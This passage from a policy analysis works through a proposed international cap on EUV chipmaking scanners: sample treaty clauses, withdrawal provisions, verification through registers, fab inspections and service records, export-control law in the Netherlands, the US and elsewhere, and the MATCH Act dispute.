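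Article VI, the Pause Button's controls and the Secure Chips Agreement all cover scanners, but none sets a numerical cap. Ansari calls controls on chipmaking equipment the most upstream point of enforcement and thinks governments could already monitor fabs and restrict equipment. He does not say how many machines would be too many either, so negotiators who wanted a cap would have to write their own.

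### A sample clause

A clause that used the capacity measure and High-NA weight suggested earlier might read as follows:

1. **Definition.** A covered scanner is any machine that can print chip patterns with light of 13.5 nanometres or less, whatever its maker or name. One unit is the capacity to expose 230 wafers an hour at a dose of 30 millijoules per square centimetre. A machine with an aperture of 0.55 or more counts as 2.3 units until the technical body sets another weight.
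2. **Baseline.** The baseline is the number of units installed in the parties' territories on 31 December 2026.
3. **Yearly allowance.** The parties may together add 96 units in 2027, 90 in 2028, 80 in 2029 and 70 in 2030. New machines and upgrades both count. An owner who retires a scanner may replace its units once inspectors confirm that the scanner no longer works.
4. **Review.** The parties review the definition, the weights and the allowances in 2029 and every three years after that. Unless they agree on a change, the allowance stays at 70 units a year after 2030.

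The allowances are invented. The 2027 allowance matches ASML's plans because most of that year's machines are already sold. The later allowances fall, while ASML's planned numbers rise.

The table assumes that the treaty takes effect at the start of 2027, sooner than any real negotiation could finish, and that the 340 scanners then in service average 180 wafers an hour, giving a baseline of 266 units. ASML plans 85 Low-NA machines in 2027 and 110 a year after that, running at 260 wafers an hour in 2027 and 2028 and 300 from 2029. The table excludes High-NA machines.

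| Year | Allowance | Treaty ceiling at year's end | ASML's plans at year's end | Ceiling below plans by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 96 | 362 | 362 | 0% |
| 2028 | 90 | 452 | 486 | 7% |
| 2029 | 80 | 532 | 629 | 15% |
| 2030 | 70 | 602 | 772 | 22% |

Capacity would still more than double in four years. The 772 units are 1.28 times the 602, a difference that algorithmic efficiency would make up in less than three months if it improved threefold a year. The gap would grow with time. If the allowance stayed at 70 units a year and ASML otherwise kept adding 143, the ceiling would be 36 percent below ASML's plans by the end of 2035.

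The 2029 allowance of 80 units equals 61 Low-NA machines, 49 fewer than the planned 110. At the average price of $270 million in the third quarter of 2026, even these modest cuts would cost ASML about $13 billion in sales in 2029.

High-NA scanners would use up the allowance much faster. If ASML shipped 20 in 2029, they would take 46 units and leave room for 26 Low-NA machines. Upgrading a scanner from 195 to 220 wafers an hour would use only 0.11 units, so an owner could upgrade nine scanners for each unit.

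The parties would also have to divide the allowance. Splitting it in proportion to existing scanners would favour Taiwan and South Korea and give nothing to countries that have none. Belfield expects critics to object that his own proposal similarly divides states into those that are allowed a dangerous capability and those that are not. An auction would be open to newcomers, but chipmakers serving AI companies would probably win most of the allowance. Negotiators could reserve some scanners for memory or phone chips, but then inspectors would have to check what those scanners printed.

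### A definition that chipmakers outgrow

The sample definition does not depend on ASML's product names, but it leaves out DUV immersion scanners. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) argues that the 2022 American export controls left a critical gap, because Chinese chipmakers could still buy immersion scanners and use them for advanced chips. Under the sample definition, chipmakers anywhere could do the same.

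Negotiators could give immersion scanners a weight as well. On ASML's estimate of nine EUV steps or 34 DUV steps for a 7-nanometre chip, one immersion exposure does about a quarter of the work of an EUV exposure. An immersion scanner makes at most 2.4 million exposures a year, or 274 an hour. Its weight would be:

(274 ÷ 230) × (9 ÷ 34) = about 0.32 units

The 220 immersion scanners that ASML plans for 2028 would then count as about 70 units, more than three quarters of that year's allowance. The weight is rough, because the comparison covers only one generation of chips and many immersion scanners are not used in place of EUV.

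Extending the cap to these machines would also affect industries well beyond AI. Fortune (2023) warned that restrictions on DUV equipment could affect general-purpose chips for military vehicles and consumer electronics unless governments targeted them narrowly. CSIS makes a similar point about the Chinese memory makers CXMT and YMTC, which rely heavily on ASML's equipment. If they lost access to new machines or service, device and server makers elsewhere would pay more for memory. A narrower rule could cover only immersion scanners in fabs that make advanced processors, but enforcing it would require knowing which chips each fab makes.

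The fixed weight for higher apertures would also become outdated. A Hyper-NA machine with an aperture of 0.75 could do the work of up to four of today's Low-NA scanners, but it would count as 2.3 units until the technical body changed its weight. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can make urgent changes to some limits immediately, for up to 30 days, including the limits on training runs and chip clusters but not the definition of chipmaking equipment. A scanner treaty would need a similar power to change weights, so that a new model could not enter service with a weight known to be wrong.

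### A rush to buy before the rules apply

Real talks would take much longer than the sample assumes. If they lasted all of 2027 and 2028 and the treaty set its baseline at the end, ASML's planned deliveries alone would raise it from 266 units to 486. Every machine that arrived before then would raise its owner's permanent share without using any allowance.

ASML has few scanners left to sell for 2027, so eager buyers would compete for places in the queue rather than add many machines. A government could subsidise its chipmakers to order early, or to take machines before their fabs were ready, and a company that could not pay would fall behind permanently. Phone makers would lose out if scanners sat unused while memory and processor fabs elsewhere waited for them.

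Negotiators could prevent this by fixing the baseline at the date talks began. But they would then have to count the 195 machines delivered during the talks, or about 220 units, against later allowances. At 80 to 90 units a year, that would use up about two and a half years of additions. Owners who had made down payments would demand exemptions, and governments would probably grant them. A promise to declare every order during the talks would at least show who was buying early.

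Exempting older machines tends to postpone the dispute. New Dutch export controls took effect in January 2024. By April, the US government was reportedly urging the Netherlands to stop companies from servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese customers had already bought (Fortune, 2024). Owners who installed scanners early under a treaty might face the same pressure, so they would also buy spare parts.

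### Leaving the treaty with the machines

The sample clause does not say what happens when a country withdraws. Suppose a country joined, installed 50 scanners within its allowance and then withdrew. At Patel's rate, those scanners could print enough chips each year for 14 gigawatts of AI data centres, and the treaty would no longer limit how the country used the scanners.

The MIRI draft requires a country to give 12 months' notice before withdrawing. During that time, it must either transfer its advanced chipmaking equipment to a place approved by the Executive Council or make it permanently inoperable. MIRI acknowledges that this requirement goes beyond the withdrawal provisions it could readily find in earlier treaties, and that North Korea left the NPT despite the sanctions that followed.

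The rule depends on a government cooperating just after it has decided to leave. Moving 50 scanners would also be a huge job. Disabling their optics would be much quicker, but the fabs' owners would lose equipment worth more than $13 billion, and a government that wanted the chips would have a strong reason to stall. The treaty should require AI chip production to stop on the day a country gives notice, because 12 months of normal operation would yield another 14 gigawatts of AI chips.

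A better safeguard is to consider the risk of withdrawal before each delivery, as the MIRI draft does. A cap on the total cannot do this, because it counts every scanner equally, however likely the host country is to withdraw. The two promises would work better together, with the cap limiting the world's capacity and licences controlling where it goes.

If a country left anyway, ASML could stop supplying parts and service. Nobody has published a good estimate of how long EUV scanners would keep running without them. CNAS expects China's DUV machines to deteriorate significantly within a year of losing that support. If EUV scanners lasted equally long, a country that kept printing through the notice period and the following year could make up to 28 gigawatts' worth of chips.

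## Verifying the promise

A government that gives up the right to buy more scanners will want proof that other governments have done the same. Inspectors would have to find out whether a scanner exists, where it is and which chips it prints, each harder to establish than the last. They could largely learn the first two from ASML's records, because the company builds every scanner and keeps servicing it afterwards, but only the fab's owner knows which chips a scanner prints.

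### A register of every machine

ASML already keeps something close to a register. In spring 2026 the company prepared a document for officials in Washington that lists 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned ones, according to Jacobs in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China*. The count agrees fairly well with Patel's estimate of 250 to 300 at the start of the year. At 65 deliveries a year, 20 to 30 of the 314 would have arrived since January, so the total at the start of 2026 would have been 285 to 295. By the end of the year it should reach about 350 to 360, slightly more than the 340 implied by the midpoint of Patel's range.

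A treaty register of scanners would need more than totals, and the terms that MIRI's draft treaty sets for large clusters of AI chips would suit it. Each country would have to list the chips' location, type and quantity, with serial numbers where they exist, and update the list at least every 90 days. Owners would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving any chips. ASML plans 85 Low-NA deliveries in 2027, so each quarterly update of a scanner register would add about 21 machines.

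Inspectors would want a list of EUV scanners from ASML and another from the owners. They would match the two by serial number and seek an explanation for any machine that appeared on only one. The Dutch government would have to let ASML hand over its list, and the governments of Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and any other country with EUV fabs would have to require one from the owners.

The register should also include decommissioned machines. The 26 are about 8 percent of the EUV machines ASML has built, and each contains the kind of parts that the Shenzhen team has been salvaging. The MIRI draft treats a broken or surplus AI chip as a working one until officials have certified its destruction, and negotiators could apply the same rule to scanners.

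ASML wrote its document because the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had asked its managers whether an EUV machine had reached China. American officials told Bloomberg that ASML had shipped Chinese customers EUV-related equipment, including special transport gear. They provided no records and did not claim to have proof of a working machine. ASML denies shipping either a machine or the related equipment. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?* reports that many industry experts think it highly unlikely that a whole machine was shipped, but that some think parts could have reached China through suppliers or other third parties. In early July the Dutch trade minister said his government was not investigating.

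The dispute shows why a register kept by the manufacturer is not enough. ASML has an obvious interest in its own answer, and the US government did not accept it. Inspectors who had seen all 340 machines could have shown that no declared machine was missing, but they could not have settled the question of parts. The register should therefore also list optics and lasers, as the Pause Button proposal does, and give each its own serial number.

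### From the factory to the fab

Matching two lists would not reveal a scanner that ASML and its customer had both left out. To rule that out, inspectors would have to watch the factory. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 is a precedent. It allowed inspectors to monitor the gates of former missile factories continuously, and to weigh and sometimes x-ray any vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile, but not to enter the factories. ASML's gate would be easier to watch, since a scanner weighs 180 tonnes and fills about 20 trucks.

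The optics allow a second check, because every scanner needs a set from Zeiss:

sets in ASML's buildings = sets at the start of the year + sets received − scanners shipped

If ASML began the year with 30 sets of Zeiss mirrors, received 88 more and shipped 85 scanners, inspectors should find 33 sets, most of them inside half-built machines. If they found 32, the missing set might be in an undeclared scanner. It might also have gone to a fab as spare parts, so Zeiss and ASML would have to record replacement mirrors separately. Germany would have to grant access to Zeiss's delivery records, and the Netherlands to ASML's clean rooms.

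Inspectors could then seal the containers, check the seals at the fab and note the serial numbers as engineers put the machine back together. Reassembly takes months, which would leave plenty of time for a visit. These checks would prove that a particular scanner had arrived in a particular building. Moving it later would again take a large crew, and according to ASML's document, customers cannot relocate a scanner without the company's help. That is plausible if the owner wants the machine to work afterwards, but less so if the owner only wants the parts.

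### Visits to the fabs

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, by Scher and Thiergart, claims that fewer than 20 facilities make cutting-edge AI chips, based on a 2024 overview of the industry and TSMC's list of its own fabs. Ansari, using a different source, puts the number of fabs for all chips finer than 14 nanometres at fewer than two dozen as of 2023. The MIRI draft says that most AI chips come from TSMC's 5-nanometre process, which perhaps only two or three plants support. The count therefore depends heavily on which fabs are considered relevant.

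For a scanner treaty, 20 sites is probably too low. Memory takes about 40 percent of the EUV exposures for an AI data centre, so inspectors would also have to visit the memory fabs of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, as well as development sites. Chipmakers are also building new fabs. But even 40 sites would be a small job by the standards of the International Atomic Energy Agency. According to the MIRI draft, the agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, with over 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals.

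Inspectors could save work by checking a random sample of scanners, but not much. Suppose owners had secretly removed four of 340 scanners, enough to print the chips for about one gigawatt of data centres a year. The chance that a sample contains none of the four is roughly:

chance of missing all four = (1 − share of scanners checked)^4

To have a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation, inspectors would have to check about 150 machines, or 44 percent of the total. Since the scanners are in a few dozen buildings at most, inspectors might as well check every machine once a year.

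Between visits, cameras could show that a scanner had not moved. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests monitoring data centres with cameras like the IAEA's, which are built so that inspectors can tell if someone has tampered with them. Ansari argues that governance hardware should be judged by whether it makes tampering visible, since a state with enough money can probably defeat any device. A camera filming only the outside of a scanner would reveal nothing about the chips, so fab owners should find it easier to accept than other measures.

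Scher and Thiergart estimate that fab inspections, including cameras and interviews with employees, could start within a year. Ansari rates physical inspection as possible now. Both are judgements about technology, and neither rests on a trial in a working fab. Agreeing on the rules could take far longer. Belfield notes that the IAEA settled its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. If scanner inspection rules took as long, a ten-year treaty would expire before they were settled.

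### Why it is hard to learn what a scanner prints

Inspectors could use the scanners' operating logs to find how many wafers a fab exposed, at what dose and with which masks. They could then compare the total with the fab's purchases of blank wafers and its declared output. A fab with 40 scanners that starts 100,000 wafers a month on a 3-nanometre process should log about 2 million exposures a month, or about 20 per wafer. If it logged 2.5 million, it might be printing undeclared wafers.

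But exposure totals reveal little about which kind of chip the fab makes. Phone and AI processors made on the same process both need about 20 exposures. If the fab moved 10,000 wafers a month from phones to AI, its exposure count would stay the same, but it would make enough Rubin processors each year for another 2.2 gigawatts of data centres.

If inspectors could verify the output of a fab making 100,000 wafers a month only to within 1 percent, the fab could hide 1,000 wafers a month. At 6.4 Rubin processors per wafer, that is about 77,000 processors a year, equal to roughly 670,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips. A training run of 10^26 operations takes about 39,000 H100s. A 1 percent error is therefore too large for verifying a limit on AI chips, though it would be acceptable for a limit on the number of scanners. The maker would still need memory for the hidden processors, so inspectors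 should check memory and packaging too.

To separate the two kinds of chip, inspectors could ask for the masks and the log's details, but these contain the secrets that fabs guard most closely. They show how many EUV layers a process uses, what dose each layer gets and how often wafers fail, all of which would help Samsung or Intel catch up with TSMC. They also contain the designs of customers such as Nvidia and Apple, which a contract chipmaker cannot freely share. The inspectors would also come from governments with chip companies of their own. ASML cannot supply the information either, since it says it has no access to its customers' proprietary data, as Bangkok Post's *Taiwanese chip giant has invasion defence ready* reports.

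A blurred photograph of a finished wafer would be enough to tell AI processors from phone processors without revealing the more sensitive details of the circuits. AI processors are much larger, so far fewer fit on a wafer. A fab could defeat this test by printing each AI processor as several small dies and joining them in the package, and some large server chips may be mistaken for AI processors. Inspectors could check again at the packaging plant, where high-bandwidth memory distinguishes AI chips, and follow the finished chips from there, but each further step requires access to another company.

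Scher and Thiergart suggest that a small group of experts from each country could examine any designs that remain in doubt, under strict information security. Belfield wants data centre inspections to be designed so that they protect trade secrets, for example by looking only at randomly chosen chips. A fab could also let inspectors pick a few wafers from each month's output. Owners would still have to trust the experts, and TSMC would have the most to lose if one of them leaked information.

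### Spare parts and service

EUV scanners need constant care. ASML's *Customer support* says that a stopped machine can cost a customer thousands of euros a minute, so the company uses diagnostic data to predict failures and schedule maintenance. AnandTech reported that EUV machines were available only about 75 percent of the time in 2019. A redesign was cutting the time to replace a damaged mirror module from 48 hours to between eight and ten.

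Service records would help inspectors, because undeclared scanners need parts too. ASML would have to share its records, and TRUMPF, which makes the lasers and has its own service network, could provide a second set. But a single year of records would be too crude to reveal one or two extra machines. Suppose each scanner uses ten of a certain part a year and the parts fail at random. A fab with 20 scanners would use about 200 a year, give or take 14. Two undeclared scanners would add 20, which could be chance. Over four years they would add 80, against a normal variation of about 28, and chance would be a much less likely explanation.

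In May 2024, Bloomberg Law's *ASML, TSMC Can Disable Chip Machines If China Invades Taiwan* reported that ASML had assured the Dutch government that it could disable the scanners remotely. The information came from anonymous sources, and ASML, TSMC and the Dutch trade ministry declined to comment. A longer version in the Bangkok Post says ASML can force a shut-off as part of its regular servicing and updates. The Register found it unclear how this would work. ASML would not discuss a "kill switch" with The Register but confirmed that its machines need a lot of maintenance.

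A remote switch presumably needs a connection, which an owner who planned to cheat could cut. ASML says in its 2026 document that it automatically detects any loss of connectivity across its EUV fleet. If so, the connection would be more useful to a treaty for revealing disconnected scanners than for shutting scanners down. The treaty body would need its own copy of the signal, or it would depend on ASML to report disconnections by its best customers. Owners would also have to agree to share the signal, and they could insist that it show only whether the scanner was on and connected.

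There is little evidence of how long a scanner would run without ASML. Bloomberg's sources said that EUV machines "quickly stop working" without the company's spare parts. Andrew Buss of the market research firm IDC told The Register that they would not run for long without constant attention. Neither gave a number of days or described a test. Some customers, including TSMC, do part of the routine maintenance themselves under joint contracts, so their scanners would probably run longer than those of customers who leave everything to ASML, especially if they had stockpiled parts. ASML's older machines have lasted a long time, but Powers (2023) credits this to refurbishment, so it doesn't show how long a scanner would run without the company.

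A simple model shows how much depends on the answer. Suppose a country with 50 scanners, which can print chips for 14 gigawatts of data centres a year, loses all service, and its output then falls by half in each fixed period:

output after the cut-off = yearly output × halving time in years ÷ 0.69

| Time for output to halve | Chips still printed after the cut-off |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.7 gigawatts' worth |
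| 6 months | 10 gigawatts' worth |
| 1 year | 20 gigawatts' worth |

The owner could slow the decline by stripping some scanners for parts to repair others. Negotiators who want to rely on a service cut-off should therefore ask ASML to share failure rates in confidence. ASML must have such data, since it sells predictive maintenance. *Component Redesigns and the Impact of Their Implementation Policy*, by Neefs, Lamghari-Idrissi and colleagues, two of whom work at ASML, models how redesigning parts that often fail affects the number of failures across a fleet.

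### Fabs that nobody has declared

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten claim that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because the fabs needed to make them are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to remain true in the coming years but give no figures for size or complexity.

Large fabs are easier to detect than small ones because they use more power. According to TechInsights' *EUV Lithography*, an EUV scanner uses up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year, an average of 1.2 megawatts, and EUV scanners account for about 11 percent of a fab's electricity use. On those figures, a fab draws roughly 10.6 megawatts per scanner. A fab with 20 scanners would need about 210 megawatts, and intelligence agencies would probably notice its power lines and construction site. A fab with one scanner would need about as much power as a 10-megawatt data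 centre, which is near the limit of what satellites reliably find, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. That scanner could support production equivalent to 875,000 H100s a year.

Electricity data is also little help in monitoring a fab that inspectors already know about. Adding one scanner to a fab with 20 would raise its consumption by about half a percent if nothing else changed. Satellite images and electricity data are much better suited to confirming that a fab has shut down, which is how *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* proposes using them.

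A secret fab would be hard to hide mainly because chipmaking is so complex. Even a small fab needs an EUV scanner, which it could get only from ASML, as well as many other specialised machines, pure chemicals and experienced engineers. Scher and Thiergart estimate that only hundreds to thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI development, chip design or chip fabrication, and suggest keeping track of them. This approach has limits. Staff on the Shenzhen EUV project used false names, and the public heard of its prototype only months after it was completed, though intelligence agencies may have known earlier.

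A line that uses only DUV scanners would be easier to hide. At SMIC's estimated yield of 20 percent, about 400 wafers a month would produce enough Huawei Ascend chips in a year to match 39,000 H100s. That is less than 1 percent of the 45,000 advanced wafers a month that SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to make. A government could run these wafers through a declared fab that makes other chips, so it would not need to build a secret one. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how the IAEA checks building plans for hidden rooms and pipes, but such checks would not find a hidden batch of wafers on an ordinary production line.

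The claim in *How to Catch a GPU* is convincing for EUV fabs that make chips in large numbers, but doubtful for small production runs in countries that already have advanced fabs. Koopmanschap and Barten concede that covert fabs become feasible as the computing power needed for a dangerous model falls. They expect hidden data centres to become undetectable sooner, because data centres can be smaller than any fab. Scher and Thiergart also warn that highly capable AI systems could help develop new ways of making chips, which inspectors of the present supply chain would not be watching.

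### Signs of a violation and false alarms

Most signs of cheating also have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible violation | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A scanner stops sending data | The owner is moving it or running it in secret | Network fault, power cut or upgrade |
| A serial number is missing at a visit | Someone has diverted the scanner | It is still in containers, or a clerk has made an error |
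| A fab orders too many spare parts | It is supplying an undeclared scanner | It is building a reserve, or a batch was faulty |
| Exposures exceed what declared wafers need | The fab is printing undeclared wafers | Test wafers, repeated exposures or a process with more layers |
| A large building appears with heavy power lines | A secret fab | A data centre or a factory for older chips |

On any given day, some scanners would stop transmitting for legitimate reasons such as maintenance. At 90 percent uptime, about 34 of 340 scanners are out of action at any moment. Many of those would still be connected, but a treaty body that sent inspectors whenever a scanner stopped transmitting would soon run out of inspectors and frustrate fab owners. It could ask ASML and the owner to announce planned work in advance, and investigate only interruptions that were unannounced or lasted more than a few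 days.

Two independent signs of a violation are much stronger evidence than one. A scanner that goes offline for a week is probably broken, but if its camera has also failed and the fab has stopped ordering parts for it, inspectors should visit. Unusual parts orders alone would be a poor basis for an accusation, because fabs have good reason to stockpile parts if they expect a service cut-off.

How quickly inspectors need to arrive depends on what they suspect. Nobody can take apart a 180-tonne scanner, move it and get it running again within a week, so inspectors who arrived a few days after an alarm could still tell whether it had gone. But workers can carry a suspicious batch of wafers out of the building in minutes, so inspectors would need cameras or staff already on site. Fab owners will resist that kind of access most.

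## Getting the Netherlands, its allies and China to keep the promise

Inspectors can report a violation, but only governments can punish one or hold their own companies to the limit. No government controls the whole supply of scanners. The Dutch government licenses the finished machines, companies in Germany and the United States make parts that ASML cannot easily replace, and most of the machines are in Taiwan and South Korea. China would have to accept limits on a machine that it cannot buy and is trying to build.

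### Who can stop what

| Government | What it could stop | Main legal basis today | What that law misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | New scanners and spare parts | EU Regulation 2021/821 and a Dutch regulation of 2023 | Deliveries inside the EU |
| Germany | Zeiss optics, Trumpf lasers | EU Regulation 2021/821 | Sales to ASML, which stay inside the EU |
| United States | Cymer light sources, and foreign machines that depend on American technology | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Scanners at home |
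| Japan | Photoresists and other chipmaking supplies | Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act of 1949 | Production by Japanese subsidiaries abroad |
| South Korea | Technology leaving Samsung and SK Hynix | Industrial technology protection act | What the fabs print |
| Taiwan | Technology leaving TSMC | Rules on helping China's chip industry | What the fabs print |

The EU regulation covers dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* explains that the EU cannot order controls on chip technology. But Article 9 of the regulation lets each member state restrict goods that are not on the common list, for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands cited this article when it introduced its own rules on chipmaking equipment in 2023.

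Germany could use the same article for optics and lasers sold outside the EU. But dual-use goods mostly move freely between member states, so Zeiss would not normally need a German export licence for the mirrors it sends to ASML. Germany would probably need a new law to stop these shipments, or would have to rely on the Dutch to stop the finished scanner. Dutch export controls have a similar gap, because a scanner delivered to Intel's fab in Ireland is not an export from the EU.

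No ally's export controls reach as far abroad as those of the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, the Commerce Department can require a licence for goods made abroad with American technology. Since December 2024 the rule has covered foreign chipmaking equipment that contains any American chip, and it counts a chip as American if a fab used American machines to make it. CSIS concludes that this covers effectively every chip. Scanners contain many chips, so the United States can claim authority over almost any scanner.

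Japan's control over materials could affect scanners that are already running, since fabs use up photoresist with every exposure. But companies can get around such controls. When Japan began to require individual licences for exports of hydrogen fluoride, fluorinated polyimide and related chemicals to South Korea in July 2019, Japanese firms legally moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries, according to a World Bank analysis that CSIS cites. To prevent this, a treaty would have to bind companies and their affiliates wherever they operate.

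The South Korean and Taiwanese laws restrict technology that leaves the country. Neither lets officials cap the number of scanners in a domestic fab or inspect its wafers for a treaty, so both governments would need new legislation. They could not take ready-made rules from the Wassenaar Arrangement, the main international forum for dual-use controls. Wassenaar adds items only by consensus, which can take up to three years, and Russia is a member. Its founding document also rules out measures directed against any one state.

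### How the existing controls came about

The effort to keep ASML's machines out of China is the only real test of a scanner control. It began during Donald Trump's first term, when an EUV scanner was due to go to a Chinese customer. According to amuse on X's *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a partisan opinion newsletter, the machine had too little American content for Washington to block it under the rules at the time. The secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, therefore went to the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and the Dutch saw an American intelligence assessment. The export licence lapsed in 2019, and ASML never shipped the machine.

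The dispute then moved to DUV immersion scanners. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of 11 types of its own chipmaking equipment and pressed its allies to do the same. Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints* reconstructs the talks that followed. The American and Dutch governments reached an unpublished deal in January 2023, and the Dutch issued their regulation in June.

The regulation required a licence for immersion scanners with an overlay of 1.5 nanometres or less. Overlay measures how precisely a scanner lines up a new pattern with the one already on the wafer. The rule covered the NXT:2000i and newer models but left out the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, which Chinese fabs could also use for advanced chips. In October 2023 the United States covered those itself by claiming authority over Dutch machines with any amount of American content if they were going to advanced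 fabs.

The Dutch government took over licensing of both models in September 2024. Techzine's *Dutch government 'harmonizes' ASML restrictions with US* describes the change as the same rules under a different regulator. Chinese customers gained nothing, but the government could again say that it controlled its own exports.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 Republicans and Democrats in Congress introduced a bill to settle such differences by law. The Senate's version, the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), had two sponsors from each party. As introduced, the bill named five Chinese chip companies and gave allies 150 days to match American controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. The bill would also affect Japan's Nikon and Canon.

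The House committee's version, the *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), sets out the procedure in detail:

1. American agencies list the equipment that China, Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot make in volume at comparable quality. The text suggests optics and lasers as candidates.
2. Diplomats ask allies to refuse nearly all sales of this equipment to those countries and to require a licence for servicing it in advanced fabs.
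3. If an ally has not done so within 240 days, or 300 with a single waiver, the Commerce Department applies American controls to that ally's exports.
4. The department can lift them once the ally adopts equivalent rules, but has to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally has materially weakened those rules.

Servicing includes remote diagnosis, software updates and training. The law would expire after five years. Its fourth step is worth copying in a treaty, because it offers a wavering member a way back and sets a deadline for responding if that member wavers again. The difficulty is that one country would judge all the others.

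The Dutch objected to that, and to the MATCH Act's content. In written answers to parliament, *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen* (Hoogeveen and Sjoerdsma, 2026), trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma explained that European and Dutch export controls do not single out countries, that officials judge each application on its merits, and that a control is not a ban. The MATCH Act requires bans that single out countries. Sjoerdsma took his case to Washington in June, when he told Bloomberg that keeping sensitive technology out of the wrong hands had to happen "on a voluntary basis" (The Straits Times, *Netherlands lobbies US to drop chip curbs targeting ASML sales*).

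ASML's finance chief, Dassen, estimated that a full ban on servicing in China would cut the company's revenue by 14 to 15 percent and its operating income by 16 to 17 percent, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). By then the Dutch foreign ministry was calling the bill's reach into other countries "unacceptable".

On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Netherlands at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026) quotes the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, saying that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed". The French minister said that the EU would respond if European companies such as ASML suffered, according to a Lithuanian report, TV3's *ES ragina JAV neriboti ASML įrangos eksporto į Kiniją*.

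Congress went ahead anyway. In early December the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which has passed every year for half a century. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that, in one concession to the toolmakers, companies would need American permission to service restricted machines rather than face an outright ban. The defence bill had not yet passed, and the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the matter with Trump at the G20 summit in mid-December.

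### What the controls achieved and what they provoked

Seven years after the licence lapsed, nobody has shown that China has a complete ASML EUV scanner. Several governments with different interests have therefore kept the central promise through three American administrations and several Dutch cabinets. This has reduced Chinese chipmakers' output. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports an industry estimate that their yield on advanced chips printed with DUV is about 40 percent, compared with the usual 80 percent. Other estimates are lower.

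The DUV controls did much worse, largely because they came slowly and in pieces. The Dutch and Japanese governments announced their plans in March 2023, but Japan enforced its controls only in July and the Netherlands in September. In the interval, China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, mostly from the Netherlands and Japan, according to a Financial Times analysis of Chinese customs data cited by CSIS.

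China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 percent in 2022 to 40 percent in 2024. By one estimate Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, and more than half of them arrived after the end of 2023, when the first Dutch limits on DUV were already in effect. Some make ordinary chips for cars and appliances, and China would have bought many of the machines anyway. But IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough to expand for three years, which weakens any later ban on sales.

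The controls also gave Chinese toolmakers a protected market. Local suppliers' share of the equipment sold in China has risen from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the broker Bernstein. If ASML stopped servicing its machines in China, that might speed up the toolmakers' progress further. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told the Hindustan Times that the abandoned machines would probably pass to Shanghai Aishengna, a Chinese lithography company, which could hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart.

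A treaty should therefore be enforced soon after it is announced and cover a whole class of machine from the start. The EUV control worked partly because it stopped the first delivery, so China had no EUV machines to maintain or copy.

### Whether ASML gives the Netherlands leverage

The forum post cited earlier argues that the EU could hold AI development "hostage" by cutting off European scanners, optics and parts. Dylan interviewed senior former American and Dutch officials about the DUV talks to test a related claim, that controlling such a chokepoint gives a medium-sized country influence over a great power.

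The Dutch appeared to do well out of the January 2023 deal. They took months to act on it, then issued licences that let ASML keep shipping until January 2024. China received 21 DUV machines in October 2023 and 16 in November. The American controls of October 2022 also hurt American toolmakers, and a senior Commerce Department official called them a "down payment" to win over allies.

Dylan's interviews point to a different explanation. The two sides had agreed the timetable in advance, and the United States would not have imposed its own controls unless it expected them to hurt Chinese chipmaking. Once the Americans noticed the extra shipments, the Dutch revoked the licences. American officials could have used the foreign direct product rule from the beginning, and one called it a "pistol on the table". They held back mainly because President Biden wanted to rebuild alliances. No former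 American official named Dutch retaliation as a reason for delay.

Dylan concludes that a chokepoint confers leverage only if:

- the stronger country cannot easily replace it
- losing it would cost the stronger country more than the weaker one
- the weaker country can withstand retaliation for long enough

ASML clearly meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second depends on how losses are counted. If the Netherlands blocked all 85 Low-NA scanners planned for 2027, ASML would lose about $23 billion in sales at the average price of $270 million. If AI took a quarter of the exposures, those scanners would have supplied chips for about six gigawatts of data centres a year, which cost about $300 billion to build. The buyers would lose far more than ASML, although they could make up part of the shortfall by taking wafers from phone makers.

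But the Netherlands fails the third condition. ASML would lose its income at once, while the shortage of chips would begin about a year later and grow slowly, so the Dutch government would have to endure a year of pressure before the threat did much damage. During that year the United States could cut off Cymer's light sources. EUV deliveries would already have stopped, but Cymer also supplies light sources for DUV scanners, so ASML could lose much of its remaining business. The United States could also impose tariffs or financial measures, or cast doubt on its defence commitments.

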